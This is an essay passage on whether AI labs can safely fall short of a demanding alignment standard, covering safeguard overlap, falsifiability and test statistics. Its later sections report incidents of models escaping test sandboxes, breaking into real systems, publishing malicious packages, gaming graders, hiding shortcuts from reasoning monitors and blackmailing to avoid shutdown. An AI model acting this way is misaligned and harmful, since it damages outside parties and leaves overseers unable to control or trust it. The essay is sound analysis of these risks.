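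This shows that messy projects can succeed, but not how often. Failed projects also look messy up close. The people who eradicated smallpox could fail in one district and return the next year, whereas a project that fails its first critical try can't start over.

Karnofsky argues that the burden of proof is on the pessimists, because an AI takeover is a fairly specific event and nobody should treat it as certain without a strong argument. A pessimist could reply that keeping control of machines much smarter than people is also a fairly specific event. A better reason to put the burden on pessimists is that certainty is a stronger claim than doubt. Karnofsky only has to show that survival is a real possibility, while someone who dismisses partial measures has to rule out nearly every way they could help.

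Karnofsky considers three reasons why his picture might be hopeless. AIs could become far more capable than their supervisors before anyone has aligned a human-level system. Human-level ability might be very hard to get without dangerous ambitions. Or a few misaligned AIs might be able to do more damage than many aligned ones could prevent. He finds all three plausible but gives each less than a 50% chance. Even so, if each had a 40% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be a 78% chance that at least one was. That would still leave a 22% chance that none was true, which is more than the 10% chance of success he claims.

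In 2023 he was somewhat reassured that the best models learned mostly by imitating human writing, with very little reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a system for its results. He guessed that this would change for the worse, and developers do now rely on reinforcement learning much more. But he has not become more pessimistic. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of a later interview, he gives roughly even odds of a good outcome even if people remain reckless, though he also says that they are taking far more risk than they should.

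Karnofsky's and Yudkowsky's estimates are both judgments, because there is no record of past superintelligences to calculate them from. But if Karnofsky is roughly right, even modest measures would help a great deal.

### Many safeguards that sometimes fail

Sam Bowman, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote *Putting up Bumpers* in April 2025 to describe what a company might do without the deep understanding that Yudkowsky asks for. He doubts that anyone will understand alignment well enough in time to know beforehand whether an attempt will succeed. He hopes instead to catch failures and correct them.

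Under Bowman's plan, developers train a model with ordinary methods and check for signs of bad intentions inside the model, in its written reasoning and in its behavior under unusual conditions. If they find a warning sign, they look for a rough cause, go back to a point in training before the problem arose, and try again. They release the model only when the warnings stop, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Bowman thinks half a dozen such checks, each done well, could catch any dangerous misalignment in an AI of about human ability, although he wouldn't rely on any one of them alone.

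Anthropic did something like this on a small scale with Claude 3.7. It tested partly trained versions, found the model cheating on programming tasks, and changed the training, which reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it. The result suggests that the process can improve a model. It is weaker evidence that the process would work on a model that is trying to deceive its makers, because ordinary tests were enough to detect Claude 3.7's cheating.

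How much the checks prove depends on how often training produces an aligned model. Suppose they pass every aligned model and catch 99% of misaligned ones. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, only about 1% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If only one in a hundred does, about half of the models that pass will be misaligned, and if one in a thousand does, about 91% will be. Someone who thinks alignment is almost impossible would therefore learn very little from checks that someone who thinks it is fairly easy would find nearly conclusive.

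Repeatedly failing alignment tests should make a developer more worried, both because it suggests that aligned models are rare and because each correction may favor models that pass the tests without being aligned. Bowman thinks a company with excellent, varied checks might correct and retest its models thousands of times without weakening those checks much, while a company with only two or three checks could be in trouble after a handful of rounds.

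The other danger is that the checks fail together, as several copies of one AI watcher might. Dung and Mai point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) that ten safeguards that always fail in the same situations are no better than one. Even a little overlap can matter more than the number of safeguards. If a shared weakness defeats all ten in 5% of cases, the system will fail at least 5% of the time, and adding an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness won't lower that minimum.

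A mediocre safeguard may help a company more than a good one if the mediocre one fails for different reasons than the company's existing safeguards and the good one resembles them. Suppose the existing safeguard misses 10% of dangerous acts. Adding one that misses 5%, all of which the first also misses, would leave 5% undetected. Adding one that misses 20%, but independently of the first, would leave only 2% undetected.

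Dung and Mai examined seven alignment methods and seven things that could make them fail, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that pretends to be aligned early in its training. The cheap methods that fit easily into current training, including training on ratings from people or other AIs, shared almost all of their weaknesses. All but one of the seven methods were vulnerable to a model that learns the wrong lesson from its safety training and behaves badly in new situations. The exception was Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. It would probably be less capable for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a reason not to build it.

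Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It also leaves out monitoring and safety tests, which are most of what Bowman proposes. Looking inside a model may work in cases where watching its behavior doesn't, so his checks could fail together less often than the training methods do. But a misaligned AI, unlike a fire or a leaking pipe, might search for the cases that all the checks miss. Bowman therefore wants researchers to build misaligned models on purpose and try to get them past every check. If one gets through, the checks aren't good enough, but if none do, he counts that as only indirect evidence of safety, since a model could be misaligned in ways the researchers never thought of.

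### Leaving the rest to AI

Bowman expects his approach to start failing once AIs become much better than people at reasoning, because they might get around the checks in ways no human tester could have imagined. He hopes that by then developers will have trustworthy AIs of about human ability that can do much of the research needed to align stronger ones. Google's plan contains a similar step. If this works, a company only has to meet enough of the standard on its own to build a system that can help it meet the rest.

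Michael Dickens, a critic of the AI companies' safety plans, thinks this is a terrible bet. He says companies that plan to have AI solve alignment are admitting that they can't solve it themselves and are relying on a method nobody has ever used. He compares them to a space agency that has only wooden rockets and reports good progress because it has switched from maple to oak. He also doubts that people could check the AI's work. If an AI is smarter than its makers and they don't yet know how to align it, they have no good reason to trust its alignment research. He guesses that if companies carry out the plans as they usually describe them, there is more than a 50% chance that everyone dies.

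Dickens's rule is to assume that a problem of unknown difficulty is harder than people think. This is sensible for planning, since people tend to underestimate unfamiliar work. But the problem could also be easier than it looks, so the rule doesn't make partial effort worthless. His stronger point is that a company shouldn't gamble everyone's life on that chance.

Dickens also asks whether companies would use their AIs this way. They already employ many human researchers, most of whom work on making AI more capable. A company with human-level AI would probably have a rival only a few months behind, so it would have the same excuse as now for putting most of its AIs on that work.

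One reply is that a small share of resources may be enough. If a company keeps spending 5% of its resources on alignment, AI could speed up alignment research and research on new abilities by the same factor, and alignment might keep pace. Alignment might even advance faster if a shortage of computing power slows work on new abilities more than work on safety. But an equal speedup helps only if 5% is enough today, and faster research gives people less time to notice a mistake before the next, more powerful system arrives.

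Bowman accepts that aligning even a human-level system could be slow and expensive, and that his plan would then work only if competitors and regulators gave developers as much time as they needed. Under this plan, a company can therefore leave much of Yudkowsky's standard unmet, but if alignment is hard, it will still need lead time or an agreement that makes its rivals wait.

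## Whether the claim can be tested before it matters

How much of the standard a company can safely skip depends on how hard alignment is, so it would help to learn how hard it is before anyone builds an AGI. Critics say people who expect doom have made this impossible by holding a view that no evidence could disprove.

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. People who call a claim unfalsifiable may mean that nothing could ever count against it, as with the claim that the sky is either green or not green. They may mean that the decisive observation would come too late. For example, driving a truck onto a frozen lake would test the claim that the ice will break under it, but if the claim is true, the driver could drown. Or they may mean only that the people making the claim have never said what would change their minds. For example, an investor who predicts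 a crash every year may have a testable theory but never have tried to test it.

If "adequate" means meeting Yudkowsky's six conditions, the claim that an inadequate project leads to catastrophe is testable in principle. If a company that met none of them built a superintelligence, and fifty years later people were alive, healthy and still in charge, the claim would be clearly refuted. But Yudkowsky wants to prevent that experiment, and if he is right, nobody would survive to record the result. The dispute is therefore about whether any evidence could show who is right without running the experiment, and whether the pessimists have said what that evidence would be.

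### The complaint about evidence

Barnett and colleagues want Yudkowsky and Soares to base their forecast on a theory that has already succeeded with weaker systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand that the two produce a hostile superintelligence. As they understand it, the theory is that current training methods give AIs alien preferences, and they think people would probably have seen signs of this by now if it were true. Millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never came up in training, often giving them new tools, and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone.

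Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that anyone could explain away any behavior this way. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or planning to poison everyone. Without specific evidence of a plot, they say, the sinister explanation is implausible.

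It is reasonable to trust a coworker who brings cookies, because long experience has taught people that very few coworkers are poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience with AIs that could kill people and get away with it. The cookies themselves don't show that the coworker is trustworthy, since a poisoner would bring them too. The analogy does show that suspicion needs a reason. Yudkowsky and Soares think their account of how training works gives one, and friendly behavior by itself doesn't show that the account is wrong.

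The complaint about timing is harder to answer. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, or how easy it would be to make such capable systems act friendly, and that they responded to each surprise by saying that their theory had been compatible with it all along. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists several kinds of misbehavior by recent models, including blackmail and extreme flattery, as what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues think all of them fit a theory of "human drives" better. Neither side cites a list written beforehand of which misbehavior would count as alien, so both can claim the same cases as evidence.

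In an online reply to Barnett and colleagues' essay, S.K. pointed out that no known AI could take over or even survive without people. An AI that tried to take over would gain nothing, so one with terrible goals and a little sense might behave much like a good one. A reader commenting on a repost of the essay argued that logical arguments also count as evidence, and that some dangerous behavior may not appear until AIs are very capable. The reader also complained that when researchers do produce the behavior in a weaker model, people dismiss the experiment as a toy. Critics who dismiss such experiments should also say what experiment would change their minds.

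### Predicting the end without the path

Barnett had made a similar objection in 2024, in a comment on an announcement from MIRI. He put the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century at less than 20%, while several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of doom above 80% unless the world paused AI development. He argued that anyone whose model supports such confidence should be able to use it to make new predictions about the years before doom, so that others can check the model. To his knowledge, in twenty years MIRI had made no major prediction about AI that later evidence confirmed.

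According to Barnett, Yudkowsky's answer is that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. Barnett called this a cop-out, but other commenters gave good examples. A person playing against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can be sure of losing even if they can't guess its next move. Chemists can often predict the final products of a reaction even when the unstable substances in between are hard to observe. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say exactly when it will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour.

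Barnett agreed that such cases exist but doubted that AGI was one of them. Chemists have strong theoretical and experimental reasons to expect a reaction to reach equilibrium. He had seen no comparable argument that the world after AGI must settle into one particular state, let alone a state without people. He also thought the chess comparison relied on many unsupported assumptions, including that people and AIs would be playing a game only one side could win, that all the AIs would be on the same side, and that they would want to win.

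Another commenter pointed out that a sound forecast of an outcome usually comes with some forecasts about the path to it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can predict where telescopes will see it before impact, even if she can't predict its color. Someone who expects an epidemic to infect millions of people within five months has some idea of how many it will infect within two. Climate scientists who make forecasts for 2100 almost always make them for 2040 and 2070 as well.

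This is a good objection, and the chess program and the atom don't really avoid it. Stockfish has already beaten a great many people, and a physicist can watch a billion atoms of the same kind and check that half of them decay in the first minute. People can be confident about one game or one atom because they have seen many others. Similarly, someone worried about the ice on a lake can drill a hole and measure it, and the measurement is useful because people know from other lakes how thick ice must be to hold a truck. There are no earlier cases of AGI to learn from, so pessimists need something more like the astronomer's forecasts.

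One commenter looked for such forecasts in MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, which implied that an AI could earn money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. The commenter thought these forecasts had held up well but noted that failure would have refuted nothing, since even if every AI so far lacked charisma, a later one could still have it. The forecasts are also about how powerful AI will become, and Barnett expects powerful AI too, so a forecast that tests the case for doom has to be about what AIs will want or whether people can control them.

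Small experiments may not be able to test it either. Another commenter considered the claim that an AI would kill everyone if it pursued almost any goal hard enough. In a tiny simulated world, researchers could write a formula that detects when a simulated person dies and penalize the AI heavily for it, but nobody knows how to write such a formula for the real world. The claim could therefore be true of the real world even if it is false in every world simple enough to experiment on. The commenter added that the lack of experiments shouldn't count against the claim for this reason, though this is not a reason to believe it.

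### Comparing two theories

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, argued that a theory is only unfalsifiable relative to another theory. If two theories predict the same observations, nothing people see will favor either one. A critic who says that doom is unfalsifiable and therefore won't happen has made a mistake, because the forecast that everything will be fine is equally untested. The critic may have other reasons for thinking doom unlikely, but then has to defend those reasons.

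Optimists and pessimists seem to agree about much of what can be observed today. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyze the reasoning in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, including 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Opposing speakers disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about current facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agreed about the current state of the technology but not about how fast it will advance or whether people could recover from its failures. The two sides may still expect different things next year, so events may favor one view over the other before it is too late.

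A commenter offered Kokotajlo a counterexample. If Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute anyone who had said he never would, but if he doesn't, people who expect him can go on expecting him. So only the claim that he will never return could be refuted on any given day.

Kokotajlo replied that each uneventful day is slight evidence against the believers. Suppose the odds are even that an event will happen in the next hundred years, and that if it does, every year is equally likely. After fifty years without it, half of the possible dates have passed, and the odds have fallen to 1 to 2. But if someone refuses to give any dates, uneventful years don't count against their claim.

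For AI, ability matters more than dates. A person who thinks disaster could strike at any level of ability should become a little less worried each time a stronger model arrives without disaster. Yudkowsky has much less reason to, because he expects disaster only once AIs could defeat humanity. His position is consistent, but it would be easier to test if he said how to recognize that point before AIs reach it. Otherwise he could always say the latest model wasn't strong enough.

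The commenter also imagined a theory that allows the sky to be any color. Kokotajlo compared it with a theory that predicts a blue sky. If the vague theory gives ten colors an equal chance, a blue sky has a 10% chance under that theory and a 100% chance under the precise one, so seeing it favors the precise theory by ten to one. Someone who can explain everything afterwards should therefore steadily lose credibility to anyone who makes correct predictions in advance. Optimists can benefit from this only if they made such predictions themselves.

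Kokotajlo thought that falsifiability was also useful for judging people, since fortune-tellers avoid saying anything that could prove them wrong. He considered MIRI better than the average intellectual in this respect, but worse than some others who worry about AI. He then asked whether Barnett would make the same complaint about him. Kokotajlo's views resemble MIRI's but are less extreme, and he puts the chance of extinction or something comparably bad above 50%. Barnett said he would not tend to call Kokotajlo "unfalsifiable", who had made detailed predictions about the next several years. This suggests that Barnett's complaint is partly about how MIRI argues, since he does not make it about everyone who is very pessimistic about AI.

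### How far evidence should move anyone

Another commenter argued that MIRI's theory must have been falsifiable, because its researchers seemed to have grown more confident in it. If something they saw raised their confidence, seeing something else could have lowered it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose someone thinks the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%, that a high bar is needed to build AGI safely, and that otherwise a lower one is enough. To update the odds, she multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is on one view than on the other. Each row of this table starts from 4 to 1:

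| Observation | Chance if a high bar is needed | Chance if a lower bar is enough | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak models behave well | 80% | 95% | 3.4 to 1 |
| Weak models behave badly | 20% | 5% | 16 to 1 |
| Something the two views sharply disagree about | 20% | 70% | 1.1 to 1 |

Good behavior by weak models would lower a pessimist's confidence in doom only from 80% to 77%, while bad behavior would raise it to 94%. Before looking, she thinks there is an 83% chance of good behavior, so the likely small drop balances the unlikely large rise. Her average confidence after looking is 0.83 × 77% + 0.17 × 94%, or about 80%. If she expected the evidence to make her more pessimistic on average, she should already be more pessimistic.

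Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably treat a model's misbehavior as much stronger evidence than its good behavior, but they can't count misbehavior as support for their theory and give good behavior no weight. If blackmail by a weak model is evidence that doom is more likely, the absence of blackmail must be at least slight evidence that doom is less likely.

Barnett and colleagues could reply that small amounts of evidence add up. Ten independent observations like the one in the first row would reduce the odds from 4 to 1 to about 0.7 to 1. But a million polite conversations with one model are not independent observations. The model is probably polite in all of them for the same reason, whether because it is friendly or because it is too weak to gain from anything else.

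Some readers objected that people also learn by thinking, as when a mathematician proves a theorem without making any new observations. Another reader had become more confident of doom partly because other people's hopes for alignment had visible flaws. But the proof could have failed, and an alignment plan could have held up. If a good plan would have made the pessimists more hopeful, they have named a possible test, though they may disagree with everyone else about which plans are good.

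The observation in the last row would reduce her confidence from 80% to about 53%. A second, equally strong and independent observation would reduce it to about 25%. If such observations were available, even a very pessimistic person could change her mind long before anyone built a superintelligence. The two sides would need to agree on the percentages before they looked, because afterwards a pessimist would be tempted to say that he had expected the result too.

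### What clean tests can show

One way to try to settle the matter is to test an AI many times and see whether it ever does anything dangerous. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each trial. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So after *n* clean trials, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

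According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, it takes 29 clean trials to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10, 299 to show that it is below 1 in 100, and 2,995 to show that it is below 1 in 1,000. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

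Kaur (2026) applied this reasoning to AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts designed to elicit them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. This result is useful for common failures but much less so for rare ones. It favors a failure rate of 1 in 200 over 1 in 100 by about 14 to 1, but favors 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 by only about 1.3 to 1.

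Better tests can help more than longer ones. In one of Kaur's examples, a method of attack succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed attack then favors safety by 9 to 1. Testers using ordinary prompts to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get evidence that strong.

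If a single failure could kill everyone, a rate of 1 in 1,000 is far too high. Engineers faced a smaller version of this problem when they began to trust computers with people's lives. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and testers could rarely afford more than ten.

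Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli calculated that if one program kept improving at its recorded pace, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to make it reliable enough, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. They also considered having several teams write the same program separately, so that one version could catch another's mistakes. They concluded that tests might show that the versions fail together too often, but no feasible test could show that they fail together rarely enough.

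Optimists about AI face the same limit. If a company says its safeguards make a fatal failure extremely unlikely, a failed test could disprove the claim, but nobody could feasibly run enough tests to confirm it. A critic who rejects Yudkowsky's forecast because nobody can test it should be just as suspicious of a company's assurance that its AGI will be safe.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. If software has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and nobody has any other information about it, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

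*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. An even chance of a billion hours without failure requires a billion hours of testing first. To believe the software is extremely reliable after a shorter test, a person must already have had strong reasons to think so, such as a simple design or a well-tested theory. Without those reasons, the software might still be extremely reliable, but nobody would know it yet.

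The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same program may be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew how to predict the difference. For AI, this assumption matters more than the number of trials. If people had a million conversations a day with an AI for a year and none led to a catastrophe, the 3/*n* rule would put the risk below about 1 in 120 million per conversation. But that limit would apply only to similar conversations with similar AIs. There have been no trials of AIs that could take over the world, so the rule gives no limit for them.

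Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much people should trust a new product when the same methods had always worked before. If all *n* earlier products succeeded and nothing else is known, the next has a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding. Barnett and colleagues point to the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Counting those as five successes would give the next model a 6/7 chance, or about 86%. Even this figure assumes that the next model is of the same kind as the others, which pessimists would deny if it were the first that could take over.

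Faster computers have since made much longer tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini, looking back at their paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), wrote that doubts about the test itself then become more important, such as whether the equipment that runs it and marks the answers can be trusted. Testing an AI raises another doubt, because the AI may know it is being tested. Kaur points out that if a model recognizes a test and adopts a single policy for how to behave, extra prompts can reveal only that policy.

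Littlewood and Strigini's most practical suggestion was to design systems that do not need such reliable software. Guidelines for British nuclear power told engineers never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 times it was needed, so they had to add separate backup protections. Someone who wants a lower standard for AI projects could try the same approach and show that people would survive a failure. Engineers could test the backup by making the AI fail on purpose, which is much quicker than waiting for a rare accident. But they would also have to show that the AI could not disable the backup, a problem that reactor designers do not have.

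## What evidence would show that a lower standard suffices

Existing models cannot show that an AI able to take over the world would be safe, no matter how many tests they pass. But they can provide evidence if the two sides predict different results. People who defend Yudkowsky's standard expect companies that fall short of it to keep missing the failures that matter. Critics expect the companies to make mistakes, notice them and improve.

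Four kinds of evidence should look different depending on who is right:

| Evidence | What a defender of the high bar expects | What a critic expects | Why they might still disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers find failures before they do harm | Serious failures come to light late, often through luck or outsiders | Developers catch most failures early, and get faster at it | Nobody can count the failures that are still hidden |
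| Safety methods built on weaker models work on stronger ones without rework | Methods break as models improve, sometimes without warning | Methods mostly carry over | No model so far could take over, so no method has faced the test that matters most |
| Researchers predict misbehavior before it appears | Models keep surprising their makers | Forecasts get more accurate | A vague forecast fits almost any result |
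| Developers stop or slow down when their own rules say so | Companies loosen the rules when rivals are close | Companies keep promises that cost them something | A short pause may cost little, and a company can rewrite a rule before it applies |

Yudkowsky and his critics might word these expectations differently, but the events of 2025 and 2026 give them something to check in every row.

### How long failures stayed hidden

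In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from a test. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the agent used an unknown flaw in the test environment to reach the internet. It then spent five days breaking into outside computers to get into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, apparently to look for the answers to its test.

The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the incidents went back to April and that two of the organizations had not noticed them.

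In September Anthropic published an assessment of these incidents and a fourth. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that its public models have, as is normal in such tests.

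In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, published a malicious package in a public software library, and fifteen outside systems installed it. All of them probably belonged to security firms that inspect new packages, but one leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account.

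The other two models showed more restraint. An internal research model got into a stranger's account but stopped when it recognized that its target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to quit, but the command to quit didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's machine.

Outsiders found one more case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

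In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder misbehavior on real websites, including some run by government agencies. For example, Claude had submitted sensitive forms and bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled out a form, indicating that it might know something about one of them.

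The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police site marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic said the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. It turned off internet access for Claude in all internal testing until it could show that its monitoring caught such behavior.

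Anthropic has been much faster in other cases. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff noticed in February 2026 that the model Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its work, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model was learning to impress its grader instead of doing the task. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a point before the habit appeared.

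The time it took to notice a failure varied enormously:

| Failure | Time until Anthropic noticed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview learns to game its grader | About three days of training | Staff saw strange notes in its work |
| Haiku 4.5 sends a false police tip | 72 days | Internal review |
| Earliest of the three break-ins found in July | About three months | Search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
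| Early Opus 4.6 breaks into a stranger's machine | About seven months | Staff gathered transcripts for an outside investigator |

A defender of the high bar can point out that Anthropic might have found the break-ins much later if OpenAI had not disclosed its own. Outsiders' routine defenses also worked faster than the developer's. The software library removed the malicious package within an hour, and a spam filter caught the false tip. A more capable model might get past such simple defenses.

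A critic can answer that the failures did little damage and that Anthropic found them, published them and corrected its first explanation. The slow cases were all slow because hardly anyone was looking. Anthropic had usually reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the tests. It has since built monitors that stop a run when a model tries to escape, and it says they reliably catch the behavior in these incidents. If that's true, Anthropic should find the next failure of this kind in minutes or days, and everyone can check whether it does.

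Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no more cases as severe as the first four. This result is reassuring about break-ins, but less so about misbehavior that a search by another Claude model might overlook.

### Whether developers can still see the problem

Detection often depends on a model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a task before acting. If a model writes that it is about to cheat, a monitor can flag the statement. That becomes harder if training teaches the model to leave such statements out.

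*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who counted only the admissions would have concluded that the model had become much more honest.

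Defenders of the high bar would see this as a small example of their central fear, that a correction will remove the warning sign and leave the problem in place. It also came from a configuration error, not from a carefully considered theory that proved wrong. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic found that it had made a similar mistake and accidentally trained on models' reasoning in a fraction of its runs. Two of the leading companies therefore made this mistake even though they knew they should avoid it.

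A critic can reply that Google could measure the hidden shortcuts, so the model had not hidden them very well. Google also drew the right lesson, and it cites the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalizing what models write in their reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

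A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor when nobody has trained the model to hide anything. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 break-in, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that everything around it was simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions, without the reasoning, it flagged about half. Outside testers have also found gaps in companies' monitoring of their AI agents.

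These results show that a developer should test each monitor against models that argue their way around the rules. But they don't show that monitoring is hopeless, because several of Anthropic's other safeguards, including those on its public models, would have stopped the same break-in.

### Whether safety methods carry over

In 2025 Anthropic gave a model control of a fictional company's email account. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Claude resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of such scenarios. Anthropic traced the behavior to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in its own survival, and changed Claude's training. Haiku 4.5 then got a perfect score.

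Ordinary engineering appears to have solved this problem, but Anthropic itself distrusted its early results from Haiku 4.5. According to the document Anthropic published with the model, quoted in Willison (2025), Haiku 4.5 often said it recognized the scenarios as tests. Anthropic therefore did not trust the model's behavior in them to represent what it would do in a real emergency, and did not publish the full results.

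Nine months later, the same model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The blackmail result could still be correct, because filling out a form it should have left alone is a very different failure. But the incident shows that a perfect score on one family of tests is weak evidence about performance on another. Later research on Anthropic's alignment blog describes four further kinds of failure in leading models, with examples such as altering records and hiding a change to a program.

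The break-ins allow a better comparison, because Anthropic tested several generations of models in the same conditions. It built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person. It also built coding tasks that a model could not finish without trying to get out of its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it works:

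| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

If safety methods carried over easily, Mythos 5 should not have done so much worse than the older, weaker models. Anthropic thinks it knows part of the reason. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practiced on tasks that rewarded accepting failure when faced with a legitimate obstacle. Staff suspected that these tasks made the model lazy. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs. Because of this, and because employees found that version much more usable, Anthropic released it.

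The company now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a point midway through Mythos 5's training, using a wider range of such tasks. It then scored each version for biased reasoning, meaning arguments that conveniently lead to whatever the model was already doing, on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The average was about 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 in the released model, and 2.8 in the version with more practice at stopping.

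A critic would see this as normal engineering. The developer found a likely cause, applied a remedy, and got better behavior from newer models, including Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the group. Biased reasoning had also been declining in most earlier models, although nobody at Anthropic was tracking it closely. That decline is the closest this record comes to a safety method working on a problem it wasn't designed for.

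A defender of the high standard would say that the fix came after the failure, so it doesn't show that methods carry over without rework. A single reasonable-looking decision undid the progress of several model generations, and the tests before release didn't detect the problem. The newer models still did something severely harmful in almost a third of runs.

That last figure may be too high or too low. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, which would raise it. And whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did serious harm, the model had correctly written that the situation was fake. Both models might behave better if they believed that real people would suffer.

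### Mistaking reality for a test

Mythos 5 behaved little better when the people were real. Anthropic first suggested that the models behind the break-ins had attacked real targets because they thought they were in a simulation, but further experiments made the company doubt this explanation, at least for Mythos 5.

Researchers took the responses Mythos 5 had received from outside systems during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized evidence that the systems were real in about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognize real systems, but did so far less often in the middle of a task.

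The researchers also replayed the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the malicious package, and added evidence that the library was real. The share of replays in which the model said the library was real, or might be, rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the new evidence. It abandoned that route completely only when the added text explicitly stated that the system was live on the public internet.

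Instructions also worked, but only briefly. The model stopped 90% of the time when it had just read a reminder to stay within the task, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three steps since the reminder.

Pessimists usually worry that an AI will behave well in tests because it recognizes them as tests. Mythos 5 did nearly the reverse, behaving badly in the real world while insisting that it was in a test. In either case, a developer can't assume that a model will act the same way in tests and in the real world. This supports the pessimists' point about distribution shift, though Mythos 5 is far too weak to take over.

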